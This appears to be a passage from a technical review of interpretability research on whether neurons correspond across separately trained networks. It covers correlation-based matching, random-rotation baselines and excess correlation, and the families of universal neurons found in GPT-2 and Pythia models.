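Kapoor and colleagues found no such effect in vision transformers, where they compared coordinates of the vector that gathers information about the whole image. These are probably hidden-state coordinates, which lack the privileged basis of an MLP's hidden layer, so the result does not show that MLP neurons in transformers have no counterparts.

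### Matching groups of neurons

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018), co-written by John Hopcroft, who also worked on the 2015 study, tested more strictly the idea that groups of neurons correspond. It defined a group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in another as a match if every neuron in $X$ is a weighted sum of neurons in $Y$, up to a relative error of $\epsilon$, and vice versa.

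A simple algorithm finds the largest such match. It starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes any neuron that the other layer cannot reproduce closely enough. Each deletion can make a neuron in the other layer impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats the check until no more neurons need deleting. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several architectures and datasets. The similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in those of the deeper networks. Layers near the input and output were sometimes more similar, which they attributed to the networks receiving the same images and having to produce nearly the same answers. Even in those layers, they found few matches between single neurons or small groups of neurons.

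This does not necessarily contradict the good matches in conv1, because the architectures and the standard for a match were different. For two single neurons with activations centred on zero, an error of $\epsilon$ requires a correlation of at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ in absolute value. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.87, and a pair that correlates at 0.5 would pass only if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.87.

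Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different things or whether their measure was unsuitable. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued that the measure was unsuitable because two networks can have identical outputs and no match in a hidden layer. His example fails because the two outputs differ with the weights he gives, but a simpler case supports his point. If one hidden neuron has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs and another has 2, 3 and 4, neither is a multiple of the other, so they are not an exact match. But their correlation is 1, and the next layer can remove the difference by changing its bias.

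Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, offered stronger evidence that middle layers have much in common. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images and then compares these similarities across networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different initial weights and, for each layer, found the most similar layer in every other copy. It was the layer at the same position in 99.3 percent of cases.

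Rotating a layer's axes does not change this measure, so it cannot show whether single neurons correspond. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks shared mainly these directions. A measure that requires close reconstruction of every neuron would miss much of that similarity. Two layers can therefore hold broadly similar information even when their matched groups score low.

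### Shared neurons in translation models

Li and colleagues had suggested removing the units with low correlations to see how performance changed. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues ran a similar test on language in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They trained 18 LSTMs on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduced the English input. LSTMs are networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and they were common before transformers. The three models for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences, so they differed in more than their seeds.

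Bau and colleagues ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Two of their scores use only single best matches. With $M$ as the set of other models and $N(m)$ as the neurons of model $m$, they are

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}_i = \max_{m \in M}\,\max_{j \in N(m)} |\rho_{i,j}|, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}_i = \min_{m \in M}\,\max_{j \in N(m)} |\rho_{i,j}|.$$

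The neuron from the earlier example has best correlations of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15, which average 0.75. Its MaxCorr would be 0.95 and its MinCorr 0.15. MaxCorr is high if a neuron has a close counterpart in at least one other model, while MinCorr is high only if it has one in all of them.

The researchers then set neurons to zero during translation and measured the drop in BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 10 percent of neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 10 percent lowered it by only 2 to 3. Neurons with counterparts in other models were therefore much more important to translation. Correlation may not fully explain the difference, because the test did not rule out that the top-ranked neurons were also more active, which would make erasing them more disruptive.

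Different rankings put different kinds of neurons at the top. In the same English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained more than 60 percent of the variance in eight of the ten neurons ranked highest by MinCorr. A third ranking ordered neurons by how well all the neurons of another model together could predict them, much as in the 2015 mapping experiment. Seven of its top ten neurons depended mainly on the identity of the current word. Bau and colleagues suggest that models store position in a few neurons and spread word identity over many.

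They also found a neuron in an English–Arabic model that distinguished present from past tense. Its strongest correlations were 0.66 with a neuron in another English–Arabic model and −0.69 with one in an English–French model. Taking the maximum signed correlation would have missed the negative one. In the three models that only reproduced English, the strongest correlation was −0.33, so whether a neuron had a close counterpart depended partly on the task.

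### Common units in differently trained vision models

*Rosetta Neurons*, the 2023 search for shared units described earlier, compared models that differed in much more than their random seed. Of its eight vision models, five analysed images and three generated them. The five had learned from category labels, text captions or images alone, and they included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Counterparts across such different models would suggest that the shared units reflect regularities in images, whereas counterparts found only between copies of one architecture might reflect that architecture's design.

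A generative model takes random noise as input and an analysing model takes an image, so the researchers could not give both the same input. Instead, they had a generative model produce 1,600 images, recorded its units' activations as it did so, and then ran the analysing models on those images. They rescaled each unit's activation map to a common size and correlated the maps over all images and positions. Unlike the 2015 study, this one allowed matches between any two layers.

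The shared units included detectors for noses, ears, outlines and the color red. The researchers also edited images by changing the activation maps of some of the matched units and searching for input noise that would reproduce the changed maps. They could remove the food from a plate or the beer from a glass by lowering the activations of one or two units. This is better evidence than correlation alone that the generative model's units relate to the content they appear to detect.

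Some matches were still misleading. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, units in two models were active where a tongue would normally be, possibly because they responded to the surroundings. The researchers matched each analysing model only with a generative model, so two analysing models could each match the same unit without closely matching each other, as with the reference model in the GPT-2 studies.

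The study showed that some units recur across very different models, but it searched for shared units without estimating how common they are. Gurnee and colleagues studied that question in language models the following year, returning to the simpler method of comparing networks that differ only in their seed.

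## Random baselines and excess correlation

A neuron's maximum pairwise correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because the best of 98,304 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost any neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute a second maximum over random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtract it from the first. They call the difference the excess correlation. They estimate that 1 to 5 percent of neurons are universal by counting those with a large excess, so the estimate depends on what this baseline measures.

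### How selection raises the maximum

Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 medium has no counterpart in another model, and its correlations with that model's 98,304 neurons are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Most of these correlations are close to zero, but the largest of 98,304 draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the neuron's maximum correlation would be about 0.22.

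Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general form of this effect. They study similarity scores for whole layers, where researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best pair. If $M$ comparisons between unrelated layers have mean $\mu$ and vary on a scale $\sigma$, with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, then

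$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Searching all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium instead of one layer of 4,096 neurons raises the expected maximum from about 3.6 to 4.4 standard deviations. The spread $\sigma$ matters more, since doubling it doubles the inflation.

Sampling noise contributes little to this spread in the GPT-2 studies. Two unrelated neurons will correlate slightly by chance on any finite text, by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent tokens. For 100 million tokens that is 0.0001, and the largest of 98,304 chance correlations would be about 0.0004. For the 5 million tokens that Nandan and colleagues used, the largest would be about 0.002. The noise is greater in real text, because neighbouring tokens are related and some neurons are active on very few tokens, but it is probably still small.

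Most of the spread probably comes from real but unspecific similarity. If many neurons respond a little to common words or to the type of document, neurons with quite different functions will correlate, and those correlations will persist when measured on more text. A useful baseline has to account for this similarity as well as chance.

Correcting for a missing baseline can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined evidence that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, similarity measured by centered kernel alignment had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking. Correcting for layer width and the search over layers reduced this correlation to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, based on whether two models place the same inputs close together.

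### The random-rotation baseline

To build the baseline, Gurnee and colleagues start with the activations of one layer of the comparison model, arranged in a matrix $V$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They multiply $V$ by a random matrix $R$, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. For GPT-2 medium, $R$ is 4,096 × 4,096. Each row of $RV$ is the activation vector of an artificial neuron, a sum of all the real neurons in the layer with random positive and negative weights.

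Doing this in all 24 layers gives 98,304 mixtures, as many as there are real candidates. The researchers correlate each neuron in model a with every mixture and keep the highest value. Let $b_{i,m}$ be this highest value for neuron $i$ and comparison model $m$. The neuron's baseline $b_i$ is the average of $b_{i,m}$ over the comparison models, and its excess correlation is its score $s_i$, defined earlier, minus that baseline:

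$$\varrho_i = s_i - b_i.$$

The neuron in the earlier example had maximum correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 in four comparison models. If its best correlations with random mixtures in those models were 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, its raw score would be 0.85, its baseline 0.25 and its excess 0.60.

The baseline repeats the search for a maximum, which is essential. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair's score separately and then took the highest, but the result still rose with the number of layers. The inflation disappeared only when they computed the same maximum on the random data and corrected with that. The random mixtures also use the same tokens as the real neurons, so sampling noise raises both maxima by similar amounts and largely cancels in the subtraction.

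Mixing a layer's neurons in this way keeps the layer's information, since a linear map could undo the mixing, but replaces the neuron axes with random ones. Like the rotation of image networks described earlier, the baseline therefore tests whether the axes matter. If the axes were arbitrary, real neurons would match no better than mixtures. Khosla and Williams call this possibility the arbitrary basis hypothesis. The alternative, the convergent basis hypothesis, is that networks trained from different initial weights arrive at similar axes. In their example, many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer are recognisable edge detectors, but almost none are after a random rotation.

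A network can depend on its own axes without sharing them with other networks. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy depended on its axes. They rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then did the same to each following layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the damage, and the errors were about as high as when the frozen layers had random weights. The network therefore depended on its axes, but another network could depend equally on a different set. Only a comparison between networks, such as the excess correlation, can test whether they share their axes.

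### Random directions and true rotations

Gurnee and colleagues describe multiplication by $R$ as an approximate rotation, and the approximation is loose. A true rotation preserves every length and angle, and the rows of its matrix are perpendicular and have length 1. The rows of a 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix all have lengths close to 64, and any two are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. But the matrix stretches some directions by a factor of almost 128 and shrinks others nearly to zero. The distances between activations in $RV$ can therefore differ greatly from those in $V$.

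This distortion matters little for the best-match score, because the score uses each mixture separately. Correlation doesn't depend on a row's length, and a Gaussian row is equally likely to point in any direction, just like a single row of a random rotation. The baseline is therefore the best match among 98,304 random directions, 4,096 in each layer. A score that compared the geometry of whole layers would need a true rotation.

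More importantly, as the researchers describe it, $R$ multiplies the activations without first giving each neuron the same variance. A neuron with a very large variance then accounts for much of the variance in the mixtures. Suppose a layer's neurons are uncorrelated, and one of them has 4,096 times the variance of each of the others. The best of the layer's 4,096 mixtures would correlate with that neuron at about 0.96, so even a neuron in model a that matched it perfectly would have an excess of only 0.04. Standardising the neurons before mixing them would lower the matching neuron's baseline to about 0.06.

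Other studies have used true rotations. Khosla and Williams drew random rotations and applied them gradually, from no rotation to a full one. The matching score between two image classifiers trained from different seeds fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. They found the same pattern for networks with different architectures and for networks trained on different datasets, which supports the convergent basis hypothesis for image networks.

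De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared 12 models from six families on 627 sentences and averaged over ten random rotations. They chose each coordinate's best partner using 60 percent of the sentences, then measured the correlation on the rest. This precaution is necessary with so few inputs. For a model with 768 coordinates, the best absolute correlation over 376 sentences would be about 0.17 even if all the coordinates were unrelated, but the chosen pair's correlation would be about zero on new sentences.

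With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. But random axes did almost as well, so the raw score alone is not very informative. De Varda and colleagues studied coordinates of the hidden state, so the gap could be larger for MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis.

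### Two idealised cases

The height of the random-rotation baseline depends on how much a layer's neurons have in common. Two invented cases, both much simpler than a real model, illustrate this.

In the first case, the 4,096 neurons in each layer of the comparison model are uncorrelated and have equal variance. To make the baseline as high as possible, suppose that every layer contains a perfect twin of the neuron in model a. The twin contributes about 1/4,096 of the variance of a random mixture, so the mixture's correlation with the neuron is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and is as often negative as positive. The highest correlation among the 98,304 mixtures is about 4.4 times this, or 0.07; it would be about 0.06 if only one layer contained a twin. The neuron's raw maximum is 1 and its excess is 0.93, so subtracting the baseline makes almost no difference.

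In the second case, a single signal accounts for half the variance of every neuron in every layer of both models. The signal might track how common the current word is, for example. The other half is unique to each neuron and its twin, if it has one. Any two neurons that are not twins then have a correlation of 0.5.

The shared signal makes the mixtures much better matches. Let $z$ be the sum of a mixture's 4,096 weights divided by 64, which follows a standard normal distribution. If the weights happen to be more positive than negative, the shared signal adds up across thousands of neurons, while their private parts partly cancel. The mixture's correlation with the neuron in model a is approximately

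$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{2(1+z^2)}}.$$

The baseline is 0.5 for $z = 1$. Among 98,304 mixtures, the largest $z$ is about 4.4, which gives a baseline of 0.69. As $z$ grows, the baseline approaches about 0.71, the neuron's correlation with the shared signal.

A perfect twin therefore has an excess of only 0.31, and the neuron fails a threshold of 0.5 even though the other model contains an exact copy of it. A neuron with no twin has a raw maximum of 0.5 and an excess of −0.19. Its excess is negative because the best mixture follows the shared signal more closely than any single neuron does. The same calculation for other amounts of sharing gives these values:

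| Share of variance from the common signal | Best random mixture | Excess with a perfect twin | Excess with no twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with a perfect twin would count as universal only if the shared signal accounted for less than about 28 percent of the variance. In general, the excess correlation is at most 1 minus the baseline, so a neuron whose baseline is above 0.5 cannot meet the threshold, however good its match.

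Dividing the excess by its largest possible value would remove this ceiling. Gröger and colleagues rescale their scores this way so that perfect similarity always scores 1, although they subtract a high percentile of the random scores instead of a single random maximum. In the second case, where the baseline is 0.69, a neuron with a perfect twin would score 1, and a neuron with a raw maximum of 0.9 would score 0.68, compared with an excess of 0.21. But when the baseline is close to 1, the rescaling turns tiny differences in correlation into large differences in score.

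### Shuffled inputs and untrained networks

A null is a version of the experiment without the thing researchers want to test. Random rotation is one null, and two others remove different things.

| Null | What it preserves | What it destroys | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | The trained weights, the matching of inputs and the information in each layer | The neuron axes | Whether the neuron axes matter |
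| Shuffled inputs | The trained weights and each neuron's own distribution of activations | The matching of inputs between the models | Whether shared responses to inputs matter |
| Untrained networks | The architecture, the number of neurons and the matching of inputs | Everything the networks learned | Whether training matters |

Dravid and colleagues used shuffled inputs and untrained networks as controls in their study of how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They matched neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours, so their controls give a count of matched pairs instead of a baseline correlation for each neuron.

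To shuffle the inputs, they randomly reordered one model's activations before computing the correlations, so a neuron's activation on one token was compared with the other model's activations on an unrelated token. They repeated this with three random orders at each model size, and the number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100. Even the smallest models in the study have about 40,000 neurons, so at most 0.25% of neurons matched. Almost all of the matches in the unshuffled data therefore depend on the two models responding to the same inputs.

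If all the correlations in a square matrix were independent noise, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, because each entry of an $N$ by $N$ matrix has a $1/(2N-1)$ chance of being the largest in both its row and its column. For two models with 40,000 neurons each, that would be about 20,000 pairs. The actual count of mutual pairs is much lower, probably because the chance correlations are not independent. A few neurons, perhaps those with rare but very large activations, may be the nearest neighbours of most of the others, leaving few mutual pairs.

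The shuffling test is easier to pass than the rotation test, because any shared response to the inputs is enough, however unspecific. In the second idealised case, a neuron with no twin still correlates at 0.5 with every neuron in the other model. On a long text, shuffling would reduce its best correlation to nearly zero, so its excess over a shuffled baseline would be about 0.5, while its excess over the random-rotation baseline is −0.19. Rotation is therefore the better choice for testing whether individual neurons have counterparts.

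Shuffling single tokens can also make chance correlations look too small. A neuron that responds to medical writing may be active for hundreds of tokens in a row. Two unrelated neurons with such long runs can overlap by accident far more than they would after shuffling scatters their activity over the text. Gröger and colleagues note that their statistical guarantees require interchangeable samples, and that grouped samples need shuffles that keep the groups together. For text, researchers could shuffle whole passages and leave the tokens within each passage in order.

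For the other control, Dravid and colleagues ran the same matching procedure on untrained networks with random initial weights. Over three seeds, they found only a marginal number of matches, with no consistent trend as the models grew. The matches in trained models are therefore unlikely to come from the architecture or from larger models having more candidates. With one-to-one matching, however, Brown and colleagues found that untrained image networks scored higher than trained ones at most widths.

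Researchers can also combine two nulls by running the rotation test on untrained models. De Varda and colleagues repeated their rotation test at 29 points during the training of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each time comparing two models that differed only in their seed. Before training, the original axes scored on average 0.003 higher than rotated ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the average difference was 0.014, and it had grown at every size. The small advantage of the original axes in these models therefore comes mostly from training rather than from the architecture.

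### What a positive excess shows

A positive excess means that the neuron in model a correlates more strongly, on average, with the best single neuron in each of the other models than with the best of an equal number of random directions. If many neurons have a clearly positive excess, the networks probably share some axes, not just the information in their layers. For a neuron with a large excess, the search also identifies a specific partner that researchers can examine.

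Two neurons with a high excess correlation may still detect different features, as with a raw correlation. The partner also may not be the best counterpart in the other model. A direction fitted to the data can do better than either a neuron or a random mixture, and the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found in their tests always scored well above the original axes. A low excess can mean either that a neuron has no close partner or that much of its activity follows a signal common to its whole layer.

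The excess measures the size of an effect, not its statistical significance. In the first idealised case, the best random mixture's correlation would have a standard deviation of only about 0.004 across draws of the random matrices. An excess of 0.02 would then be about five standard deviations above chance, but the match would be only slightly better than a random one.

A significance test would need many random draws for each neuron. Gröger and colleagues compute a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if there were no real relationship, from $K$ randomised repetitions:

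$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as high as the observed one}}{K + 1}.$$

Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs, but researchers could use the same p-value formula with newly drawn random mixtures. With 200 repetitions, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005. At the usual 5 percent level, testing all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium would produce about 4,900 false positives if no neuron had a real counterpart. The simplest correction, dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, would require almost 2 million repetitions. Some corrections are less demanding, such as the one Gröger and colleagues use to limit the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

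Even a reliable p-value would not show how many neurons have close counterparts. With 100 million tokens, a neuron could easily pass the test with an excess correlation too small to matter. Researchers still have to choose a threshold for the excess. Gurnee and colleagues chose 0.5 and acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

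## What the GPT-2 experiment found

Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the reference GPT-2 medium model had an excess correlation above 0.5, the threshold for counting as universal. They report this share as 1.23 percent, but the division gives 1.27. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and on Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. They give only percentages for these two models, so the counts below are approximate.

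| Reference model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The often-quoted figure of 1 to 5 percent is a range across three models, not a margin of error around a single estimate. Each percentage also describes only one reference model, and a different reference could give a somewhat different count. The high share in GPT-2 small surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation for it.

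In the January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low numbers as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They dropped this remark from the version published that June and reported only that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons pass a threshold. The later wording is safer because a neuron can miss the 0.5 threshold for reasons unrelated to whether it is a sensible unit to study, such as a high random baseline.

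### Agreement across seeds and layers

A neuron's score is an average over four comparison models, which could hide a missing counterpart in one of them. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues computed the gap between the highest and lowest of each neuron's four maximum correlations. In GPT-2 medium, the mean gap was 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones.

A mean gap of 0.105 makes it unlikely that a universal neuron lacks a counterpart in one of the four models. If a neuron has an average maximum correlation of 0.7 and a gap of 0.105, its maximum correlation is at least 0.62 in all four models. Some neurons will have larger gaps, but at most 21 percent of the universal neurons can have a gap of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 0.105.

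A neuron with no close counterpart in any model can also have a tiny gap, as with maxima of 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24, so the smaller gap for neurons in general is less impressive than it looks. The figure still rules out the possibility that many types of neuron arise in about half of all training runs. A neuron of such a type would usually have a close match in some of the four models and none in the others, so large gaps would be common, which they are not. Whether a neuron has a close match therefore seems to depend much more on the neuron than on which other seed researchers compare it with.

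Matching neurons also tend to lie at similar depths. For each layer of the reference model, the researchers calculated the fraction of its neurons whose best match was in each layer of the other models. The best matches clustered in layers at about the same depth, whereas random matching would put about 4 percent of them in each of the 24 layers.

This calculation covers all neurons, and only about 1 percent of them are universal, so the pattern must come mainly from neurons below the threshold. Their best matches are therefore not arbitrary, but they aren't necessarily functional counterparts. Neurons at the same depth receive hidden states from the same stage of processing and may share some nonspecific activity that neurons in distant layers lack.

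### Rare and strong activation

Gurnee and colleagues next compared the universal neurons with the other neurons in the same layer. Many of their statistics describe the pre-activation, which is the neuron's value before the GeLU. For a pre-activation $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, two of these statistics are

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right].$$

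A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Positive skew means the extreme values lie mostly above the mean, and high kurtosis means rare extreme values account for much of the spread. A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 on 99 percent of tokens and 9 on the remaining 1 percent would have a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98.

Like this example, universal neurons typically have a large negative input bias, which keeps their pre-activations below zero on most tokens. Their pre-activations also typically have very high skew and kurtosis, because a few tokens drive them far above zero. Other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

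One would expect this profile of a neuron that detects a single specific feature, and the researchers had predicted that universal neurons would be of this kind. One of their arguments was that if training assigned unrelated features to neurons at random, two models would be unlikely to put the same combination in one neuron. With 1,000 equally likely features and five to a neuron, there are about 8 trillion combinations, so a model with 98,304 neurons would have roughly a 1 in 84 million chance of containing any particular combination. With one feature to a neuron, the same model would have about 98 neurons for each feature.

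They also argue that networks tend to dedicate a neuron to each of the most important features, as Elhage and colleagues found in very small networks. The same features should be important in models trained on the same text, so the models' single-feature neurons should match.

Neither argument guarantees that a universal neuron has only one meaning. Two neurons that share one dominant feature but differ in several minor ones can still correlate strongly. A few tokens can also determine the correlation between rarely active neurons, as in the earlier example of the opening marker.

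The scoring method may also explain part of the association between rare activation and universality. Neurons active on many tokens probably share more of their activity with the rest of their layer. This raises their random-rotation baseline and lowers their excess correlation, regardless of how well they match.

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, measured by the sum of squares $\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ of a neuron's input and output weights. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the researchers infer that a neuron with large weights must improve the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. But when they examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium, most responded to the marker that opens each passage. These neurons may be useful to the model, but their large weights don't show that they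 represent anything important about language.

Almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when one of them is active, it reduces the component of the hidden state that activated it. These neurons lie mainly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlations. The pattern appears in all three models, so they are a recurring type even though they have no close individual matches. The researchers say they do not fully understand the pattern.

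### Families of universal neurons

To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as whether the token contains a digit. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label removes:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

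Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with $y = 1$. In the earlier five-token example, neuron A had activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1, which have a variance of 2.4. The label "is a year" applies only to "1970", where the activation was 4. The other four activations have a variance of 0.1875, so the score is $1 - (0.8 \times 0.1875)/2.4$, or about 0.94.

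For a yes-or-no label, this score equals the squared correlation between the label and the neuron's activation. The test is therefore closely related to the matching procedure, but it compares the neuron with an ideal detector instead of a neuron from another model. If two models each have a year neuron that scores 0.94, and both neurons are more active on years, then the two neurons must correlate at 0.87 or more, by the inequality for three correlations.

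The most common family is single-token neurons, which are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers. Neurons that respond to the same token can differ in which of its uses activate them. One group responds to "an", for example, which can be a word by itself, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "Gigantism". The researchers suggest that single-token neurons extend the model's embeddings, since a token's embedding may not hold all the information the model needs about it.

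Alphabet neurons are a subclass that activate most strongly on the token for a single letter, such as "b", and less strongly on other tokens that begin with that letter. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron has an excess correlation above 0.5.

After finding a neuron that is active after a comma, the researchers looked for others that depend on the previous token. They shifted the labels in their single-token tests by one position and found many more, mostly in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0. These neurons must rely on an attention module to bring in information about the previous token.

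Position neurons respond to a token's distance from the start of the passage, regardless of what the token is. One might be active only on early tokens, for example. The researchers found them by computing the mutual information between activation and position, a method Voita and colleagues had used in 2023 on OPT, another family of language models. Both groups found a variety of such patterns, so position neurons are not unique to GPT-2. In the universality experiment, these neurons were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Their presence is a little surprising because GPT-2 already has a learned embedding for each position, which could store the same information.

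Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and they occur throughout the network. To find them, the researchers labelled the text with spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and grammatical relations.

Topic neurons, the last family, respond to a subject or a type of text and are the hardest to identify automatically. One is most active on places in Canada, another on places in Japan and a third on places in Latin America, and many others are active on any text that isn't in English. The available labels were each document's source in the Pile and a set of topics the researchers had named by hand. They acknowledge that these labels miss many neurons with clear meanings.

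These families are good evidence that many universal neurons have recognisable functions, but weaker evidence that universal neurons are more likely than others to have them. The researchers describe the families qualitatively, without giving the share of universal neurons in each, and they concentrated on neurons above the threshold. To measure how much universality helps find interpretable neurons, they would also need to test a sample of other neurons from the same layers.

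### Effects on the model's predictions

The families above group neurons by what activates them, but Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the next-token prediction. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each MLP adds its output to the hidden state, so for a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ approximates the neuron's direct effect on every logit.

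Almost all universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising the logits of one part and lowering those of the other. For example, one raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that do not.

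In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the end. The researchers found this by examining the weights of every neuron in each model, without pairing neurons across models. These types of neuron are therefore distributed across layers in a similar way in each model, even though most individual neurons have no close match in the other models. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same progression.

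Counterintuitively, a suppression neuron that makes years less likely is active much more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. The researchers suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one would alone.

A few neurons appear to control the model's overall confidence instead of favouring particular tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the researchers found a neuron with unusually large weights but less variation in its effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. Its effect comes through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the final hidden state $x$ and divides by its standard deviation:

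$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(W_U\,\frac{x - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}}\right).$$

The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The neuron adds a large vector to $x$ in a direction that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. This increases the variance, so the division shrinks the rest of $x$. In an invented example with three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. Doubling the divisor halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The tokens keep their order, but the prediction becomes less certain, with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

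When the researchers fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, the prediction's entropy (a measure of uncertainty) rose sharply, while the correct token's rank hardly changed. The neuron with nearly opposite output weights had the reverse effect on entropy. GPT-2 small contains an even clearer pair of such neurons. However, in some cases raising the first neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

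Other neurons affect attention heads. A head often gives most of its attention to the opening marker. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the marker contributes 19.4 times less to the output than an average token, so attending to it nearly switches the head off. When the researchers removed one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of a layer-5 head, the head gave less attention to the marker and had a larger output. For these neurons, as for the pair that affects entropy, the evidence of a function comes from weights and interventions, not from a high correlation with a neuron in another seed.

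### Near-duplicates

Many universal neurons closely resemble other neurons in the same model. The most extreme case Gurnee and colleagues report is a group of 105 neurons that respond to the opening marker. The researchers found this redundancy puzzling because a model could apparently replace two such neurons with one whose output weights are twice as large.

Weight decay might favor the duplicates. Suppose a neuron's input and output weights have lengths $a$ and $b$. Two copies, each with the same input weights and half the output weights, produce the same total output. The penalty is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$ for the single neuron and $2a^2 + b^2/2$ for the pair. The pair has the smaller penalty if $b^2 > 2a^2$, so the output weights must be more than about 1.4 times as long as the input weights. Weight decay can therefore explain only some duplicates.

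Dropout is another possible explanation for the duplicates. It randomly sets values to zero during training, which can make spare copies useful. But in these GPT-2 models, dropout acts on the MLP's combined output, not on individual neurons, so a spare neuron would give little protection. The duplicates could also be leftovers from earlier in training that no longer serve a purpose. The researchers favour the two explanations given earlier, different rarer features and independent errors, because few duplicates have nearly identical weights.

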